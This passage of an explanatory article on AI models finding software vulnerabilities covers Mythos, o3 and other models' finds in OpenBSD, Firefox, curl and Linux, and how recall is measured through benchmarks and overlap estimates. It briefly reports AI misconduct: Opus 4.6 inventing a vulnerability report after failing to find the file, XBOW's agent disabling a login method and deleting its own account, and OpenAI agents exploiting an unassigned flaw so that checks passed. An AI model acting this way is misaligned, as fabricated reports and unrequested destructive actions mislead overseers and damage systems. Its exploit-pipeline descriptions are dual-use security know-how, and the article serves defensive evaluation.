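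| Semgrep, five models | The file, and that it contained a flaw | No complete explanation in 40 attempts |
| Semgrep, five models | The function, and that it contained a flaw | Three complete and correct explanations in 40 attempts |
| Provos, Sonnet 4.6 | Which code to examine | Found by reading, without proof |
| Provos, Opus 4.6 | The flaw itself, with further guidance from Provos | Confirmed with a crash |

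Semgrep says that AISLE, another security company, reliably got models to find the flaw by describing how it works. That tests whether a model can recognise an explanation, which is much easier than discovering the flaw. Reports that small models recognised flaws Mythos had found when shown the right function may need the same caution.

Provos argues that the ability to find such flaws depends on the harness and isn't limited to restricted models like Mythos. His result with Sonnet 4.6 supports this, and the model can't have learned the answer in training because it existed before Anthropic published its explanation of the flaw. But Provos knew which code contained the flaw, and his article doesn't give the prompt, so it is unclear how much he told the model.

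Provos's article also reports that GLM 5.1, an open-weight model, found an 18-year-old flaw in another widely used library, where a number lost some of its digits before the program used it to reserve memory. GLM ran the whole search and produced a test that confirmed the fault. Provos then used Opus 4.7 to establish how serious it was. GLM didn't find the OpenBSD flaw, but nothing in the article suggests that Provos asked it to.

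The model still matters when the harness stays the same. Carlini and colleagues ran several models once from each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source projects. Opus 4.6 caused at most about 275 crashes, nearly all of them minor. Mythos caused about 600 and took complete control of ten programs.

### Firefox, a thousand open-source projects and Linux

Larger searches have found too many flaws for luck to explain, though it could explain a single famous one. In April 2026 Mozilla released Firefox 150 with fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos found. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* rates 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low.

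Mozilla has published details of a few bugs from this work, and several are subtle. One, about 20 years old, was in the code for XSLT, a language that transforms documents. A table lookup could make the browser move the table and release its old memory while another part of the program was still using that memory. Another, 15 years old, involved limits on nested function calls, properties that a web page had added to an object, and the browser's routine for reclaiming memory. Finding it required combining facts from distant parts of the browser and working out an unusual sequence of events.

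Mozilla rates a bug "high severity" when normal use of the browser could trigger signs of memory corruption. It usually doesn't build an exploit to find out more, so the rating doesn't mean that it had a working attack. Several of the published examples assume that the attacker has already broken through one layer of protection. Mozilla said it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*.

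CVE counts barely reflect these flaws. Mozilla (2026) lists 43 CVEs for Firefox 150. It credits 35 to named researchers, three to an earlier search by Anthropic and two to its own fuzzing team. The remaining three CVEs are collective entries covering 316 bugs found inside Mozilla, including the 271 from Mythos. Ranking vulnerability classes by number of CVEs would therefore give all 271 bugs no more weight than three reports of path traversal.

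Anthropic has also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the scans had found 23,019 possible vulnerabilities by May, of which Mythos rated 6,202 as high or critical severity. People, mostly at six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6 per cent) to be real and agreed that 1,094 were high or critical.

By 2 November, according to Anthropic (2026), Mythos and its other models had found 37,966 possible flaws, and maintainers had repaired 629. The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2 per cent. That rate may not hold for the five in six they had not reviewed, because the firms give priority to the most serious reports. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also explains that "confirmed" includes duplicates and problems that the maintainers don't intend to fix.

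Outsiders have found these figures hard to check. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) objected that the company asked for trust instead of releasing details. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) found 202 fixed flaws and 245 withdrawn entries in Anthropic's public record, and so doubted the high rate of confirmed findings. That comparison is weak evidence of false alarms, because Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when an edit gives it a new record.

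Garrity's comparison of severity ratings is more convincing. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. Anthropic's contractors had earlier agreed exactly with Claude's rating in 89 per cent of 198 reports, but the maintainers know how people use their software, so their judgement probably deserves more weight.

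OpenAI ran a similar search on Linux in October. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes how it worked:

1. Agents selected about 7 per cent of the kernel, the core of the operating system, because ordinary users could reach that code and it mattered for security.
2. Other agents searched the selected code and reported 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours.
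3. A third group tried to trigger each flaw in an isolated virtual machine and succeeded with 1,724.
4. Further agents tried to turn the most promising flaws into attacks that would give an ordinary user complete control of a standard desktop system.

The successful attacks relied on 948 distinct flaws. The whole search cost about $1.2 million, or roughly $1,280 per flaw. OpenAI's totals don't include the flaws' ages, but a smaller Microsoft scan of Linux suggests that many could be old. ITPro's *AI discovers another decade-old security flaw* reports that Microsoft's 59 findings were on average more than eight years old, and that three were over 20 years old.

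### Why a low success rate can be enough

A model doesn't have to be reliable to make such discoveries, as an early result from 2025 shows. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, by the security researcher Sean Heelan, describes a test of OpenAI's o3 on the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. Heelan had found a use-after-free there himself. He gave the model about 3,300 lines of relevant code, told it to look for use-after-free flaws and urged it not to raise false alarms. It had no tools and couldn't run the code.

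In 100 runs, o3 found the flaw 8 times, reported nothing 66 times and raised a false alarm 28 times. (These figures add up to 102, so at least one is slightly wrong.) Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 found it 3 times and Sonnet 3.5 never did. When Heelan gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code, it found the flaw only once in 100 runs.

But those runs also turned up a similar flaw that Heelan hadn't known about. A user can attach two network connections to the same session. If one connection logs off, the kernel frees the user's record, even though the other connection may still be reading it. Finding this flaw required reasoning about two requests running at the same time. Heelan also realised from o3's report that his proposed fix for the first flaw was inadequate, because he had overlooked the same possibility.

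Repeated runs can make up for a low success rate. If each run has an independent chance *q* of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one of *n* runs finds it is `1 − (1 − q)^n`. If *q* is 8 per cent, 36 runs give a 95 per cent chance of finding the flaw, and if *q* is 1 per cent, it takes about 300 runs. A company can easily afford 300 runs, but somebody has to deal with the false alarms, and Heelan estimated that o3 produced about 50 of them for every real finding.

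An automatic check, such as a memory checker, removes most of this work. Carlini and colleagues report that they used such checks with Opus 4.6 and sent Firefox 112 bugs, all of which were real. But the checks also discard real flaws that the model can't demonstrate.

The check also helps the model during the search. An agent can try an input, see that nothing happens, find where the program stopped it and revise its theory. In the FreeBSD case, the researchers might have dismissed the flaw after reading the code, because a standard protection normally stops that kind of attack. They noticed that the protection didn't apply there only when Mythos built the attack.

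Memory-safety flaws also tend to follow well-documented patterns. The OpenBSD flaw was new, but each of its parts was a familiar kind of mistake.

Newer models also need fewer attempts than o3 did. CyberGym, which tests how well models analyse and exploit security flaws, gives a rough idea of how fast they are improving. El Observador's *Nadie las había visto*, citing *Wired*, reports that in April 2026 Opus 4.6 scored 66.6 per cent and Mythos Preview 83.1 per cent. Carlini and colleagues prefer to test models on undiscovered flaws because a model can't have memorised them.

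Automatic checks can still give the wrong answer. In one of OpenAI's early runs on Linux, the agents claimed 200 successful attacks and had gained complete control in every case. But human reviewers found that 20 of the attacks had used an unknown flaw instead of the assigned one, Help Net Security reports. The check had confirmed only that the attacks worked, so OpenAI added a separate test that they used the intended flaw.

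No comparable check exists for `delete_file` until somebody establishes that Alice may not delete files from projects she doesn't belong to. Without that rule, someone who runs a model 300 times can't tell which of the results are correct. This may be one reason why Mythos, which found the OpenBSD flaw, reported only about 14 per cent of the known IDORs in Semgrep's comparison.

### Flaws that models found without a crash

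If this explanation were complete, models would rarely find flaws that don't crash the program. Anthropic's published record is only weak evidence for that. Roughly seven in ten of the 95 CVEs it lists are memory errors, but the company mostly searched for memory errors, partly because they are easy to verify. The list would lean that way even if its models were equally good at finding every kind of flaw.

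Models have also found flaws that don't cause a crash. In wolfSSL, a library that billions of devices use for encrypted connections, Mythos found a way to forge the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. The library accepts a forged certificate without crashing. The harness can still check for this flaw automatically, because the rule that a library must reject forged certificates is public and absolute. A tester can present a forged certificate and see whether the library accepts it.

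The same reasoning applies to a flaw in Rocket.Chat that let anyone become an administrator without valid credentials. Every login system is supposed to prevent that. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos understands such purposes and can reliably distinguish what a program is meant to do from what it actually does. They give no figures for this, and they admit they can't confirm logic flaws as dependably as memory errors.

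Two other CVEs are harder to reconcile with the explanation because they are authorization flaws much like the one in `delete_file`. In Temporal, which runs business processes, users of one "namespace" could change or delete work in another. In Gitea, which hosts source code, a key for one repository gave access to data in others. The model found both even though the programs apparently kept working normally.

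Keeping these areas separate is a stated feature of both products, so the model could probably learn the rule from the documentation or infer it from the rest of the code. Something similar seems to have helped GitHub's harness in Outline, where a neighbouring endpoint showed what the check should have been. Finding flaws takes much less effort with an automatic check, but a model can manage without one if it can work out what the program is supposed to forbid. This is hardest when the rule is neither public nor visible in the code, such as an airline's 24-hour limit on cancellations.

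### What Mythos passed over in curl

One confirmed discovery proves that a model can find a certain kind of flaw, but even thousands don't establish what share of those flaws it finds. Nobody knows how many flaws remained in OpenBSD after Mythos's thousand runs, so its recall there could be higher or lower than its 14 per cent recall on IDORs. The OpenBSD discovery therefore doesn't prove that Mythos is better at finding memory-safety flaws than IDORs.

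In spring 2026, Mythos scanned curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote afterward that it had found one vulnerability, "as in singular one" (Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*). According to Garrity, the scan produced five reports, of which three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug.

Community members then went through the code again. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that the next big security release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, one of which was 25 years old. If all 18 were present in the version that Mythos scanned, Mythos had reported at most one of them, or about 6 per cent.

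That figure may understate the model's ability. Fourteen of the 18 flaws were low severity and the other four were moderate. Anthropic's usual harness ends with an agent that discards minor problems, so if the curl scan used it, Mythos may have found some of these flaws and then discarded them. The community effort may also have used language models, in which case the 25-year-old flaw could be another example of a model finding what a different model, or an earlier run, had missed.

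## How can anyone measure what the models have missed?

The flaws that Mythos missed in curl are known only because other people kept searching. If they had stopped in May, the scan would have given people reason to think that curl had one minor flaw left.

No large program comes with a complete list of its flaws, so measuring recall requires a substitute for that list. The substitute can be flaws that others have published, flaws that experts have marked in a test application, flaws discovered after a scan, or an estimate based on how much the findings of two searches overlap.

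### Flaws published after a model's training

A model can't have memorised the explanation of a flaw if that explanation appeared after its training ended. N-Day-Bench, a benchmark hosted by Winfunc, relies on this. (An "n-day" is a flaw that is already public.) As its maker mufeedvh explains in *N-Day-Bench*, the benchmark collects new cases every month and runs three models on each:

1. A "Curator" reads the security advisory on GitHub and writes an answer key.
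2. The model under test explores the repository as it was just before the repair, using at most 24 commands. It doesn't see the repair, but it does get hints about the sink, the operation where the flaw does its harm.
3. A "Judge" scores the report without knowing which model wrote it.

In the April 2026 run of Clauday's *N-Day-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 per cent, GLM-5.1 80.1, Claude Opus 4.6 80.0, GPT-5.3 77.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 68.5. In Trent Security's comparison, Claude Code, running a newer model than Opus 4.6, named the right vulnerability class in the right file only 8.7 per cent of the time.

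The hints probably explain much of the difference. (Clauday writes that models get no hints, but the benchmark's maker is the better authority.) A model told which operation is dangerous doesn't have to choose among thousands of files, so the benchmark tests recognition more than coverage. The judge's scores may also be too high. One reader of the published transcripts reported that in one case Opus 4.6 used up its commands without finding the relevant file and invented a report, which the judge rated "excellent". The results also combine all classes of flaw, so they can't show whether the missed flaws were mostly subtle.

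Even a well-run test of this kind over-represents easy flaws, because it includes only flaws that somebody has already found. Suppose a program has 50 easy flaws and 50 hard ones, and its maintainers have published 40 of the easy ones and 5 of the hard ones. A model that finds 90 per cent of easy flaws and 20 per cent of hard ones would score 37/45, or 82 per cent, on the published flaws, but only 55 per cent on all 100.

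This bias may be growing. Stenberg reports in *"ignore the slop"* that curl has received hundreds of vulnerability reports in recent months, and that AI was involved in every one. If other projects have the same experience, future advisories will consist mostly of flaws that models can find. A benchmark built from them would measure how often one model finds what another has already found.

A benchmark that doesn't add new cases may also test models on flaws they saw in training. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits blockchain programs, examined EVMBench, a benchmark of flaws in such programs. It concluded that GPT-5.2 and two Claude models had probably seen the relevant vulnerability reports in training. It also judged at least four high-severity entries in the answer key to be invalid, so a model that correctly ignored them would lose marks.

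Testers can also use flaws that have never been public. In *ZeroDayBench*, agents had to find and repair 22 new critical flaws in open-source programs. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 couldn't yet do this on their own, but stronger models have since replaced all three. An agent could also find a flaw and still fail the task because it couldn't repair it.

### Applications that experts have searched

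Experts can list flaws that nobody has published. Ethiack's *AI Pentesting Benchmarks Are So Bad, We Made a New One* introduces EthiBench, a benchmark of 108 flaws that experts annotated in three web applications: 60 in vuln-bank, 28 in paygoat and 20 in a blog. Ethiack sells automated penetration testing, in which software attacks a running application to find its flaws.

The blog began as an exercise for a kind of contest in which an attacker wins by reaching a hidden piece of text, called the flag. Ethiack counted 18 flaws in the blog that earn no points under this scoring, so an agent could get full marks without reporting any of them.

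Ethiack concedes that three applications are too few for a robust benchmark. The applications may also be unusually easy. Vuln-bank is a practice application with deliberate flaws, and people who write such exercises tend to choose well-known mistakes. An agent is also more likely to find something in an application with 60 flaws than in ordinary software.

The experts' list for vuln-bank includes only the 60 flaws they found. If an agent reports a real 61st flaw, the tester has to recognize that it is real and add it to the list. Otherwise the tester will count the report as a false alarm.

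Doyensec, a security consultancy, used ordinary software instead. In *Comparing AI Application Security Testing Platforms*, Carettoni and Trummer tested products from Aikido and XBOW on two open-source applications they picked at random from a list of 442: Fider, which collects suggestions from a product's users, and Photoview, a photo gallery. They gave both products the source code and a running copy of each application, and chose plans costing $4,000 per test. They checked every finding by hand, which took roughly 18 minutes per finding for Fider.

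| | Fider | Photoview |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aikido: real findings | 17 of 19 | 32 of 32 |
| XBOW: real findings | 24 of 25 | 7 of 7 |
| Real findings on both lists | 3 | 4 |
| Different real findings in total | 38 | 35 |

Carettoni and Trummer chose not to measure misses, because even a long code review couldn't guarantee a complete list of flaws. Their results still set upper limits on recall. If the matches are right, Fider had at least 38 flaws, so recall there was at most 45 per cent for Aikido and 63 per cent for XBOW. On Photoview, the limits are 91 per cent for Aikido and 20 per cent for XBOW. Someone who had seen the results for only one application could have drawn the wrong conclusion about which product misses more.

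These limits are rough, because the researchers compared the two lists only briefly and suspected that a closer comparison would match more findings. Seven of XBOW's findings on Fider had the same underlying cause. Eight of Aikido's 32 findings on Photoview were real but so minor that the researchers downgraded them to "informational".

Some of XBOW's misses may also come from how it was set up. XBOW accepted only one user account, and its support staff recommended using an administrator's. That makes it hard to find flaws that let one ordinary user reach another's data, since an administrator may be allowed to see everything. On Fider, XBOW's agent also disabled the login method and later deleted its own account. The researchers blocked the endpoints involved to prevent this, so XBOW could no longer test them.

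Aikido paid for the study, had a say in some of the constraints, and could decide whether to publish the results in full. Carettoni and Trummer say that Aikido took no part in collecting or presenting the results. Aikido's product found more real flaws, 49 against 31, but this total depends heavily on Photoview and on how one counts related findings.

### What turned up in curl after the Mythos scan

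A flaw discovered after a scan is good evidence of a miss if it was already in the code the model scanned. The Mythos scan of curl covered 178,000 lines, and Stenberg received the results on 6 May 2026. The scan's three false alarms concerned behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, according to heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*.

curl's next three releases fixed 49 flaws. Paganini (2026), in *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet*, counts 18 in the June release. The next release fixed 9, according to Stenberg's *curl 8.22.0* (2026), and the one after that fixed 22, as he reports in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*. One of the 49 should be the flaw that Mythos found, because the developers planned to repair it in June.

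The other 48 flaws count as misses only if they were already in the code when Mythos scanned it. The developers made 525 changes to curl in the 70 days before the second of these releases, and a scan in May could not have found a mistake introduced in July. But the project publishes the range of versions that each flaw affects, and at least three were almost certainly there at the time of the scan.

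| Flaw | Versions affected | First date on record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2026-10536, a use-after-free | 7.88.0 to 8.20.0 | Number reserved 1 June |
| CVE-2026-18924, a use-after-free | 7.44.0 to 8.21.0 | Number reserved 5 August |
| CVE-2026-94266, a password leak | 8.8.0 or earlier, to 8.22.0 | Published 14 October |

(The versions come from curl's *CVE-2026-10536*, curl's *CVE-2026-18924* and the list of known flaws in version 8.8.0 that curl publishes. The reservation dates come from Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-10536* (2026) and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-18924* (2026).)

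None of the three can be the flaw that Mythos reported. OSV's *CURL-CVE-2026-10536* credits the first to Joshua Rogers of AISLE, and the other two were still present after the June release. Mythos therefore reported at most one of four flaws, a recall of at most 25 per cent. If all 49 were in the code in May, its recall was at most 2 per cent. The true limit is probably between these figures, and checking the remaining version ranges could establish it.

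All three flaws have low severity. If the scan ended with a filter for minor problems, it evidently didn't remove everything the developers consider minor, because they also gave a low rating to the flaw that Mythos did report.

The two use-after-free flaws are also the kind that automatic checks detect well. According to curl's notices, a debug version of the library reveals both if someone runs the right sequence of calls. Mythos would still have had to find that sequence, and one of the flaws requires an option that hardly anyone uses.

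A much more serious flaw can't yet be counted as a miss. On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported that a hostile server could, under rare conditions, run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file with curl. The server interrupts the upload at a particular moment, which causes curl to later use memory it has already released. Tong found the flaw with OSS Scanner, Anthropic's service for checking open-source projects. If the flaw was already in curl in May, Mythos missed it and a later Anthropic tool found it. But someone may have introduced it during the summer, after Mythos had checked the code.

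These cases show that one search missed what another found, not that models are unable to find it. AISLE, which found six of the 18 flaws in the June release, also uses AI. Its post *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* calls the result "six to zero", which seems to leave out the flaw Mythos found. The comparison is also unfair because several AISLE engineers had worked on curl for about a year, while Mythos's result came from one initial scan. AISLE adds that Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of Linux, sees the same pattern there, but this is the seller's account of his view.

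The number of vulnerabilities also depends on who decides what qualifies as one. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that Anthropic's scanner sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities on 5 November. The developers confirmed five, all of low severity, and treated 36 as ordinary bugs. Three others weren't bugs, and one was completely wrong. So 91 per cent of the reports described a real problem, close to the 94 per cent that outside firms confirmed in Anthropic's wider search. But only 11 per cent described what curl's developers regard as a vulnerability.

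Stenberg says the project had recently raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. Under the old standard, some of the 36 bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities that earlier searches had missed. A change in the standard can therefore change a model's measured recall, even if the model and the code stay the same.

### Estimating the total from the overlap

Another method estimates the number of undiscovered flaws from two separate searches. Suppose one searcher finds 30 flaws and another finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The second searcher has found 12 of the first one's 30 flaws, or 40 per cent. If the second searcher also found 40 per cent of all the flaws, then 20 flaws are 40 per cent of the total, which must be 50:

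```
estimated total = (first × second) / shared
                = (30 × 20) / 12
                = 50
```

The two lists contain 38 different flaws, so about 12 would remain undiscovered. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way. They mark the fish in one catch, release them and see what share of the next catch is marked.

The calculation assumes that the second searcher is no more likely to find a flaw because the first one found it. That fails if some flaws are easier for everybody. Suppose a program really has 100 flaws, 40 easy and 60 hard:

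| | Easy flaws (40) | Hard flaws (60) | All flaws (100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First searcher finds | 28 | 2 | 30 |
| Second searcher finds | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Both find, on average | 11.9 | 0.1 | 12 |

(The averages assume that, within each group, the two searchers find flaws independently.)

The lengths of the lists and their overlap haven't changed, so the estimate is still 50, half the true number. The first searcher seems to have found 60 per cent of the flaws but has actually found 30 per cent. If there were 600 hard flaws and the two searchers still found only two and three of them, the estimate would hardly change. In effect, the method estimates the number of flaws that these two searchers are good at finding.

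The size of the error depends on how similar the searchers are:

```
estimate ≈ true total / (1 + c / (a × b))
```

Here *a* and *b* are the two searchers' average chances of finding a flaw, and *c* is the covariance of those chances, which is positive when both tend to find the same flaws. In the example, *a* is 0.3, *b* is 0.2 and *c* is 0.06, so the estimate is half the true total.

Language models are likely to have this problem. In the hardest repository of Semgrep's benchmark, four other models together added only one flaw to the best model's list, and all five missed 19 others. An estimate based on their overlap would probably have been far too low.

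The way people use models can add to the similarity. Stenberg says that whenever curl publishes new flaws and fixes, many researchers give them to their models and look for similar mistakes nearby, so their searches start from the same information. When curl reopened for vulnerability reports after a month's pause in July, he expected an unusually large share of duplicates. Many duplicates, normally a sign that few flaws remain, may only mean that researchers are searching in the same places.

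The overlap can also be misleadingly small. On Fider, Aikido's 17 findings and XBOW's 24 had three in common, which gives an estimate of 136 flaws in total. One more shared finding would lower the estimate to 102. For Photoview, the estimate is 56.

The figure for Fider seems more likely to be too high than too low. Aikido and XBOW both reported problems with security headers (instructions that a website sends to the visitor's browser), but Carettoni and Trummer didn't count these as matches because the reports named partly different headers. The two products also had different kinds of account, so some flaws were easier for one to find and harder for the other. An estimate is more reliable if the searchers have the same access and findings with the same cause are merged first.

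### What testers say models miss

People who use models for security work often report that the models miss errors in business rules, a lack of limits on resource use, races (flaws that depend on which of two operations finishes first) and flaws made of several parts that are harmless separately.

The Helm case from the DC416 talk belongs to the last group because the agents found the individual parts but missed the vulnerability those parts formed together. The speaker could see which step failed, which a benchmark score usually doesn't show. However, a single known flaw is weaker evidence than a measured miss rate.

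Models have found flaws of most of these kinds. The OpenBSD flaw combined several mistakes that were harmless on their own, and o3 found a race in the Linux kernel. Aikido reported that both of Doyensec's applications lacked limits on repeated requests. It did less well on races, since one of its two false alarms was a supposed race in Fider's login code. These finds show that models can detect such flaws, but a model could make all of these finds and still miss nine out of ten such flaws.

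Stenberg's experience is nearly the opposite of the Helm case. He complains that models combine curl's options in bizarre sequences that no real program would use, then report the result as a vulnerability. In his view, the models can combine the parts but are bad at judging whether the combination matters. curl's thorough documentation of its options may make combinations easier to explore.

Stenberg's counts also suggest that AI-assisted searches find many vulnerabilities other than memory errors. By November 2026, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, and he thinks a memory-safe programming language would probably have prevented only 14 of them. Many of the recent ones came from AI-assisted reports, though not all 81 did.

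A practitioner's list has its own biases. Someone has to find a flaw before anyone can know that a model missed it, so the list includes flaws that people can find and models can't, but not flaws that neither can find. People are also more likely to remember a striking failure like Helm than an unprotected endpoint that a model skipped.

### Comparisons with human testers

Some companies compare agents with people instead of with a complete list of flaws. NetSPI's *Evaluating Autonomous Pentesting Tools* describes EchoBench, which gives agents and people the same applications and the same definition of a finding. An agent scores 100 if it matches the people, who are currently associate penetration testers, a junior grade.

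A company can compare an agent with human testers to judge whether it could replace a junior tester, but the comparison doesn't measure recall, the share of all flaws that the agent finds. If the testers find 30 of an application's 100 flaws, an agent can match them and still miss 70. A score could also hide which kinds of flaws each finds. An agent might find more injection flaws than the testers but fewer broken business rules.

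Aikido's *Autonomous vs. Manual Pentesting Benchmark* compares AI and manual testing on four web applications in real use. Aikido says AI testing consistently found serious logic flaws that manual testers missed under time pressure, including IDORs, ways around the login and a way to forge electronic signatures. That contradicts the usual claim about subtle flaws, but Aikido sells the AI testing. To judge the result, a buyer would also need to know what the manual testers found that the AI missed, and how many hours the testers had.

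Opus 4.7 passed a test from Include Security, which has the advantage that the company wrote it to assess job applicants, not to sell a scanner. But the pass mark reflects what the company expects of an applicant, and the test software contains only flaws that its author thought of.

Having a person and a model search independently could also improve the overlap estimate. They are probably less alike than two models, so the flaws they both find are less likely to be only those that are easy for every model. The organisers would have to give both the same code and accounts, merge duplicate findings, and have someone judge each finding without knowing who reported it. The estimate would still leave out flaws that are hard for both.
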